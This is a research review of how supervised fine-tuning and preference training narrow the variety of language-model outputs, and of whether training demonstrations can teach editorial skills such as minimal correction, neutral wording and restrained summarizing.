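A model that stops making mistakes will give more similar answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety among all 16 answers and among the correct ones alone. If variety falls as much among the correct answers as it does overall, the model has lost good alternatives. If it hardly falls among the correct answers, training has mostly removed errors.

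They report that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of coding problems (MBPP) and under 10% on another (HumanEval). The scores in their appendix imply a higher share for several tasks, including over 60% for MBPP, so the contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is more reliable than the exact figures. The base model also solved few HumanEval problems, which leaves few correct answers to compare.

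Losing variety among correct answers makes it harder to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking a majority vote, a common method that helps only if the attempts differ. Two models got about 49% of algebra problems right at the first attempt. One had been through SFT and answered without reasoning, and voting raised its score by 7 points. The other, trained only by reinforcement learning, had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points.

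### Preference training in Zephyr

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested Zephyr's base model, SFT checkpoint and DPO checkpoint on 200 questions about common misconceptions. Liu sampled several answers to each question and grouped those that shared many two-word sequences. The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO.

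Liu concludes that DPO causes the narrowing and SFT does not. DPO had the larger effect, but the percentages represent only three questions after SFT and eight after DPO. In the same test on Tülu 3, the count was zero after SFT and one after the later stages.

Grouping answers by shared wording also misses paraphrases. When Liu tested a finished assistant on all 790 questions in the set, all the answers to a question fell into one group for 40% of questions when grouped by wording, and for 79% when grouped by embeddings. If post-training typically narrows ideas while varying the words, as in the Olmo 3 results, the Zephyr test could have missed much of the narrowing at both stages.

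### Fiction

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo the first 40–90% of a human story and had each write the rest, five times per opening. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| | Human | Base model | After SFT | After DPO and later |
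|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Variation in style among continuations of the same opening (base model = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 |

The first row shows how much the size of the topic shift between consecutive sentences varies. Human authors tend to stay on a topic and then shift abruptly, while the trained model shifts in more even steps.

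Most of the narrowing comes with SFT in the second row but with DPO in the third, because the rows measure different kinds of variation. The second row measures variation across stories. The base model's style was six times as varied as that of the human authors, and SFT brought it close to their level. The third row measures variation among five continuations of the same opening, which SFT reduced by only 17%. This is closer to what a user would notice on asking the same question again.

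Some of the change at SFT may come from the prompt, because the base model received only the story, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction in a chat template.

Post-training also took the continuations from more dramatic than the human ones to less dramatic. The share of sentences expressing conflict fell from 47% for the base model to 7.5% for the finished one, compared with about 20% for the human writers. The share of neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% for the human writers.

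The finished model also wrote in much the same style whichever collection a story came from. *The New Yorker* stories lost the most of their original style, since it was furthest from the model's default. Li and colleagues had no readers judge the continuations, so it is unclear how much of this sameness people would notice.

### Preferences already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that when SFT makes a model's answers more alike, the shared answer usually comes from pretraining. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints. After SFT, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and later training stages raised it only slightly. Earlier researchers had picked these prompts because models tend to answer them alike, so similarity is probably lower for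 ordinary requests.

They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 of LIMA's demonstrations and 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics. For most of those topics, the resulting model still favored one image, such as a river for time. Since the demonstrations didn't contain these images, the preferences must have come from pretraining.

Next, they added one metaphor about each test topic and trained the model again. When that metaphor used the model's most common image, the image appeared in 48–92% of its answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1–12%. When it used food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning", the model never adopted the image and kept writing about rivers.

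The experiment by Fortier and colleagues supports the claim that a single demonstration has far more effect when it agrees with what the model already tends to write. They conclude that SFT can amplify a shared answer but not introduce one. This is too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time were enough to teach it in their own experiment.

They also tested base models without fine-tuning. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With that same prompt, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors, respectively.

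So a base model can give uniform answers when the text sounds like an assistant. But recent base models may have seen assistants' text in pretraining, as Olmo 3 did, so some of these preferences could come from earlier assistants. Even if the base model already had the preference, post-training affects users by making the assistant's voice the default.

### Variety that matches the demonstrations

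Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared a model's variety with that of the people whose answers it was learning. Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

If people choose three survey options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two people picked at random agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model chooses the same options 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.665. The ratio of the model's probability to the human one is 1.75, so the model's answers are too alike. A ratio below 1 would mean they are too varied.

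Researchers fine-tuned four small assistants on real answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

They repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems, measuring structural similarity instead of exact matches. Before SFT, the two Gemma models' answers were less varied than the human solutions, and the two Qwen models' answers were more varied. SFT moved all four models towards the human level, so the same loss increased variety in the Gemma models and reduced it in the Qwen models.

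This is because the gap between the two matching probabilities provably can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss. Excess loss is how far the model's average loss on the target population is above the lowest possible value. A model that has learned the target well must therefore have about the right variety.

SFT on little data can make a model's answers more alike. Before training, one Qwen model came closest to the variety of human answers, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 after training on a small sample, then recovered with more data. One reason is sampling error. Suppose people split 50–50 on a question, and small samples lead one copy of a model to learn 70–30 and another to learn 30–70. The copies are right on average, but two answers from the same copy match 58% of the time instead of 50%.

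The collision ratio doesn't measure whether the model gives the right answers. A model that swapped the first and last options in the example above would still score exactly 1. All four models were already finished assistants, so the experiment measures the effect of further SFT.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

These results suggest that SFT brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its demonstrations. The demonstrations varied little when they were traces from two teachers, and much more when they were survey answers from thousands of people. When the data contains little that bears on a question, as with a single metaphor about time, the answer depends on the model's existing preferences.

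The more variety SFT removes, the less DPO can remove afterwards. DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the conversational Olmo 3 but by only 4 in the reasoning version, which had little left after SFT. Studying only one version could therefore lead to a different conclusion about which stage is responsible for the loss than studying the other.

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because studies use different tasks and measures. Training that mostly removes errors in code can remove good alternatives in other tasks, and a count of shared phrases can miss a drop in the variety of ideas. In fiction, even two measures of style applied to the same checkpoints gave different results for which stage of training made the writing more alike.

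### One style, many answers

A developer who fine-tunes a model on a house style wants some features of its answers to be uniform. For example, every description of a town should use plain wording, no matter who asks or how often. But if every demonstration gives the population, then the market, then the bridge, the model may also learn to choose those same facts each time. It may then describe a town without mentioning the steelworks that employs half the residents.

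The demonstrations should therefore vary in content but share a consistent style. For a request with many good answers, such as a book recommendation, the developer could include several of them in the same plain style. Several people or models could write the answers, and one editor could revise them all. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teacher models, though they didn't test this directly. None of these studies tried to make style uniform while keeping content varied.

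An embedding score may not show whether this worked, because texts in the same tone can score as more similar even when their content differs. It would be safer to count distinct content, such as how many different books the model recommends in 50 answers.

### A loss that tries to keep variety

Another approach is to change the loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT narrowed the output of several models. They suggest this happens because the model neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations and forgets alternatives it learned in pretraining. They also analyze GEM, an earlier method that weakens the pressure towards certainty by calculating the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the model gives the demonstrated word 80% and one alternative 20%, sharpening might turn this into 94% and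 6%. Because 94% is already close to certainty, the loss is small and training does less to raise the word's probability further.

GEM does this at every token, including those with only one sensible choice, such as a digit in a calculation. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, protect variety only where the model sees several options. Where the model's two most likely tokens have a fairly low combined probability, they add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

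penalty = (p − ½)²

Here p is the probability of the demonstrated token. At p = 0.8, the penalty cancels about half of the ordinary loss's push to raise p. The best setting for Llama applied the penalty to roughly the 30% of positions where the model was least certain.

They used each loss to fine-tune two assistants on 20,000 examples, then trained both further with reinforcement learning. Self-BLEU measures how much wording a model's answers share, so lower means more varied, and they reported it for Llama only. The other columns give average accuracy on eight mathematics tests:

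| | Self-BLEU, Llama | Llama 3.2 3B: after SFT | Llama 3.2 3B: after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 Math 7B: after SFT | Qwen2.5 Math 7B: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 43.1 | 22.3% | 35.7% | 43.3% | 56.0% |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6% | 32.7% | 40.9% | 55.5% |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0% | 37.7% | 42.3% | 57.2% |

SED-SFT made the answers more varied but slightly less accurate, and the models then gained more from reinforcement learning. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning needs some attempts at a problem to succeed and others to fail. But the gains were only 1 to 2 points, and they depended on where the penalty was applied. With other choices, Llama's final score ranged from 34.2% to 36.9%, sometimes below the result for the ordinary loss. Self-BLEU also measures only wording, so the answers may not have contained more ways of solving a problem.

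Chen and colleagues tested SED-SFT only on mathematics, and it could make a house style harder to teach. Its penalty applies wherever several words are likely, whether they express different ideas or differ only in tone. If a plain adjective and "vibrant" are both likely, SED-SFT may keep them both likely, even though the developer wants the model to stop using "vibrant".

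## Can demonstrations teach editorial judgement?

Demonstrations can teach a model to leave correct text alone, which is one part of editorial judgement. There is some evidence that they also help a model write neutrally and work out what a text needs. There is very little evidence that they can teach it to check facts or avoid overstating claims.

An editor who turns a folder of notes into an encyclopedia article makes several kinds of decision. In SFT, a model gets only the prompt and the finished answer, so what it can learn depends partly on how much of the decision those two texts reveal:

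| Task | What a demonstration reveals | Direct evidence from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only what needs changing | The whole decision, if the prompt contains the original and the answer is the edited version | Yes for grammar, some for neutrality |
| Deciding what matters | What the editor kept, and also what the editor left out if the notes are in the prompt | Some, using criteria written by a model |
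| Keeping claims within the evidence | The decision, but only if the evidence is in the prompt | None in the studies below |
| Checking facts | Nothing, because a checked date looks the same as an unchecked one | None in the studies below |

Even when a demonstration shows an editorial decision, it usually doesn't show the reason for it. Suppose the notes on the invented town of Harwick mention a steelworks, a market and three bus routes, and the article leaves out the buses. The editor may have thought the buses unimportant, doubted the source or run out of space. Each reason would lead to a different choice for the next town.

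Most research on these tasks has tested finished assistants or commercial tools. It shows where those products fail, but not what SFT could achieve.

### Changing only what needs changing

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' and language models' revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, each revising a first draft after reading an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Even when the prompt asked for only the necessary corrections, the models' versions had 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the original drafts. In the students' own revisions, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

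The comments covered content as well as wording, so they may have prompted some of the assistants' changes, but they don't justify all of them. One student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison.

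SFT can make a model more restrained. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, already a finished assistant, to correct sentences by learners of English. They varied how many of the training sentences needed no correction. In the last version, they also paired each corrected sentence with itself, so that "Alice has a cat." became both prompt and answer:

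| Training pairs | Share containing an error | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| The same, plus sentences that were already correct | 65–69% | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| The same, plus each corrected sentence paired with itself | 40–41% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

Precision and recall here measure how well the model's changes matched the annotators'. F0.5 combines them as F1 does, but gives more weight to precision because a wrong correction does more harm than a missed error:

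F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The first model was trained only on sentences that needed correction. Adding sentences that needed none made its changes more reliable, but it also missed more errors. The result supports including plain, unchanged passages in the training data for a model that rewrites promotional prose.

The annotators' own mistakes limit what the model can learn. Staruch and colleagues used another model to restore normal spacing in the training data, and that model sometimes corrected the text as well. They checked a sample of those cases and found that most of the corrections were necessary. They estimate that annotators missed errors in at least 5–6% of the examples, and each of these examples trains the model to leave an error in place.

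Careful prompting can now do nearly as well as fine-tuning on this task. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of permitted correction types and several sentences at once, and the model's F0.5 score came within 0.4 points of the best single fine-tuned model's. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) samples several corrections and takes a majority vote on each edit.

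### Neutrality editing

Grammar rules settle most questions about learners' sentences, but often no rule settles whether a phrase is neutral. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers took sentences that Wikipedia editors had rewritten to remove bias, and asked the models whether each version was biased or neutral. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting the policy in the prompt made no significant difference, and neither did adding ten of the editors' earlier decisions on the same topic.

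GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but also made many changes that they hadn't. It mostly added words, whereas the editors mostly deleted them. Crowdworkers still judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editors' 70% of the time. If a developer used crowdworkers like these to choose demonstrations, the model could learn to make unnecessary changes.

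The models may have done badly at detection partly because they were given little context. An editor who knows the article and its sources can object to a word that looks harmless in a single sentence. In earlier research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people identified the biased word only 37% of the time. Another team trained a model on before-and-after pairs in which only one word was at fault, and its rewrite matched the editor's 46% of the time. This is direct evidence that demonstrations can teach some of the skill, although that model dates from 2020.

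Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, provide a newer comparison. Four writers produced 300 answers to questions on disputed topics, such as the US drinking age, and annotators scored each answer for neutrality. The researchers then compared several ways of training a model on this small set. Their preferred method was reinforcement learning that updates only a small number of parameters. The strongest alternative was apparently SFT with the same restriction:

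| | Strongest alternative | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall neutrality | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Includes supporting details | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| Avoids oversimplification | 68.7% | 91.4% |

The alternative's answers were almost always neutral, but many lacked the details that make an account of a dispute useful. Reinforcement learning may have had an advantage because it can also learn from poor answers, and 43% of the answers in the set fell below the threshold for neutrality.

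This is a narrower skill than an encyclopedia editor's. Hoffmann and colleagues excluded topics with a scientific consensus and deliberately gave emotional and spiritual arguments the same standing as scientific ones. The training therefore gave the model little practice in deciding how much weight each side deserves, which Wikipedia's policy requires of editors.

### Claims broader than the evidence

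A summary can be neutral in tone and still claim more than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- turning a result about the people studied into a general rule, such as "parental warmth is protective"
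- moving a result from the past tense to the present
- turning a result into a recommendation

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. These rates subtract the share of source texts that already contained a broad conclusion. For example, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained one, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves, so its rate was 45%. When it was prompted to avoid inaccuracies, the rate rose to 60%. Claude models had the lowest rates, at up to 20%.

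Not all of these changes are errors. "The drug reduces blood pressure" may be justified even if the abstract used the past tense, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim. But specialists who summarized the same articles for a medical newsletter did not broaden the conclusions significantly. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

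The newest models in the study date from early 2025. *Generics in science communication* (2026) again warns that chatbots may summarize findings more broadly than the scientists who reported them would accept. It also suggests that fine-tuning a model to trust scientific sources, as a defense against misinformation, could make the model accept broad claims too readily.

SFT could plausibly help here. Hedging a fact from memory requires the model to estimate how reliable its memory is, but when it summarizes an article, the evidence is in the prompt. A demonstration can therefore show exactly how an expert limited a claim. The specialists' summaries, paired with the articles, would be a natural source. Science journalism would be riskier, because reporters often overstate findings too.

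### Facts lost in rewriting

Tools that rewrite text can change or drop details, even though rewriting should be easier than summarizing because nothing needs to be left out. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, audited 11 commercial "humanizers", which rewrite machine-written text to get it past AI detectors. In October 2026, the tools rewrote the same 33 texts, 20 of which contained a number, a name or a quoted phrase. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35–65% of the 20 texts.

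Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and many of those did no harm. Only six of the 15 phrases were statements by named people. Others included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which a rewriting tool might reasonably reword. The tools altered at least one number or name in 11–58% of the texts that contained any. The rate for any single tool is uncertain because there were so few texts. The researchers used AI systems, not people, to check the program that found the changes.

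An open humanizer with 12 billion parameters kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in US government texts. But it reworded at least 12 of 18 quoted phrases, most of them statements by named people, despite an instruction in its prompt to leave quotations unchanged. The commercial tools rewrote different texts, so the comparison doesn't show that the open model is better.

A developer can keep such errors out of demonstrations by using a program to check that every number and name in the original appears in the rewrite. Training on these demonstrations could teach a model to copy details faithfully, but not to check whether they are right. If a draft says that a market opened in 1878 and the editor finds 1887 in the town records, the finished article gives only 1887, so a model trained on it learns the new date but nothing about how the editor found it.

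### Copying the manner without the competence

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general argument that imitation copies a writer's manner more readily than the writer's competence. Like the superficial alignment hypothesis, it holds that a model's abilities come mostly from pretraining. But Gudibande and colleagues warned that answers learned from demonstrations could look much better than they were.

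They fine-tuned base models, including LLaMA, on conversations with ChatGPT. They used only SFT, so no later training stage can explain the results. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then compared style and accuracy:

| | LLaMA base model | After SFT on ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
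| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on factual questions (13-billion-parameter LLaMA) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

In one example, the fine-tuned model's explanation of a machine learning algorithm had the same layout as ChatGPT's: an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's was mostly correct, but the fine-tuned model's was completely wrong.

The factual score may have dropped partly because the test required an exact match with a short answer, and a model trained on chats may reply in full sentences. When the researchers instead used about 6,000 short factual questions and answers as demonstrations, the score rose to 27, which closed most of the gap with ChatGPT. However, those demonstrations also taught the format of the test.

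Gudibande and colleagues partly counter their own argument by finding that demonstrations focused on one task can improve performance on that task. A few thousand examples of careful editing might therefore achieve more than a broad mixture of good answers. They also found that a larger base model helped more than additional demonstrations. Base models have improved a lot since 2023, so a current one may already have the skill to edit well and need demonstrations to make careful editing its default.

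### Demonstrations that include the reasons

Demonstrations can also include the writer's drafts and reasons. For the Harwick market, the answer could begin with a note: "The source gives only the year the market was founded, so the article can't say it has run ever since." The article would follow, so the model would be trained to predict the reason before the sentence that depends on it. Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT on worked solutions can keep reducing reasoning errors in mathematics. But the imitation argument also applies to notes, since a model could learn to write plausible ones without making better editorial decisions.

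None of these studies tested SFT on an editor's drafts and notes. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) came closest, by adding written criteria to the demonstrations. For each request, Qwen3 32B listed 15–20 possible requirements, merged them into five to eight, and described poor and good answers for each. It then wrote five answers, and the researchers kept the one that scored best. The request and criteria together became the prompt.

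They trained Qwen3 4B on about 15,000 of these demonstrations. On a writing test scored from 0 to 1 by a judge model, the model scored 0.68 before this training. Plain SFT raised this to 0.73, SFT with the criteria to 0.82, and further reinforcement learning to 0.86. When Qwen3 32B generated the criteria directly, without the separate steps of listing and merging, the score after SFT was about 0.10 lower.

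This is direct evidence that SFT works better when demonstrations state what the answer should achieve. It's weaker evidence that the writing model learned to identify these goals without help, because it also receives criteria when someone uses it. A second small model, trained on 19,000 requests and their criteria, generates the criteria for each new request.

### Criteria learned from expert writing

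Criteria written by a model can favour machine-written text over good human writing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed one section from each of several well-written computer science papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements. When the same two models judged the results, they preferred the machine-written sections to the human originals 63.5–84.6% of the time. When they scored the sections against criteria that a model had generated for each paper, the machine-written version scored higher every time.

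Their method, RL-XAR, assumes that the expert's version is better and searches for criteria that agree:

1. A model writes criteria for each missing section, and a judge model uses them to score the human and machine versions.
2. Another model looks at the cases where the machine version scored too well, and revises the instructions for writing criteria.
3. Once the human versions score higher, reinforcement learning trains a writing model to satisfy the criteria.
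4. The researchers can then repeat the process to find weaknesses that remain.

In a trial on 13 papers, the human sections at first scored 4.2 points lower than the machine versions on a ten-point scale. After the scoring criteria were revised five times, the human sections scored 2.8 points higher. The original criteria were long checklists of the paper's contents, so they rewarded sections that restated the whole paper. The revised criteria rewarded choosing what belonged in the section, and the instructions for writing the criteria included the principle "Omission Is a Virtue". The revised criteria described this choice explicitly, while a finished section shows it only indirectly.

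Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 27B on papers, stories and Wikipedia articles. The scores below use the learned criteria, with human writing set at 10:

| | Paper sections | Story continuations | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Best other model | 9.4 | 6.8 | 8.9 |

These scores are biased toward the trained model, because it had practiced on many of the same criteria. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the sections the trained model wrote for their own papers to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. Both comparisons were small, but results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance.

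The Wikipedia result is the most relevant to reference prose, and it is the weakest. Li and colleagues suspect that their judge model was not good enough to recognize the better articles. Missing knowledge may also have contributed. The task description gives the model only a title and a section heading, so it would have to recall the facts about a fairly obscure subject, and better judgement about what to include can't make up for not knowing them.

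Training on the criteria also had side effects. The average sentence in the model's stories grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Adding a reward for matching human sentence length and similar features brought the average down to 20 without lowering the main score. For papers, the first round of training raised the score on one set of criteria but lowered it from 10.4 to 7.0 on a set the model hadn't been trained on. A second round, which included those criteria, reversed the drop.

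RL-XAR uses reinforcement learning, and the main results don't include a model given SFT on the same expert passages. Each passage could serve as a demonstration, with the rest of the paper as the prompt and the expert's section as the answer. The experiment with novelists' books suggests that SFT on expert prose can remove clichés. Teaching a model what to leave out may be harder, because the finished passage doesn't show whether the expert omitted a detail deliberately or never thought of it.
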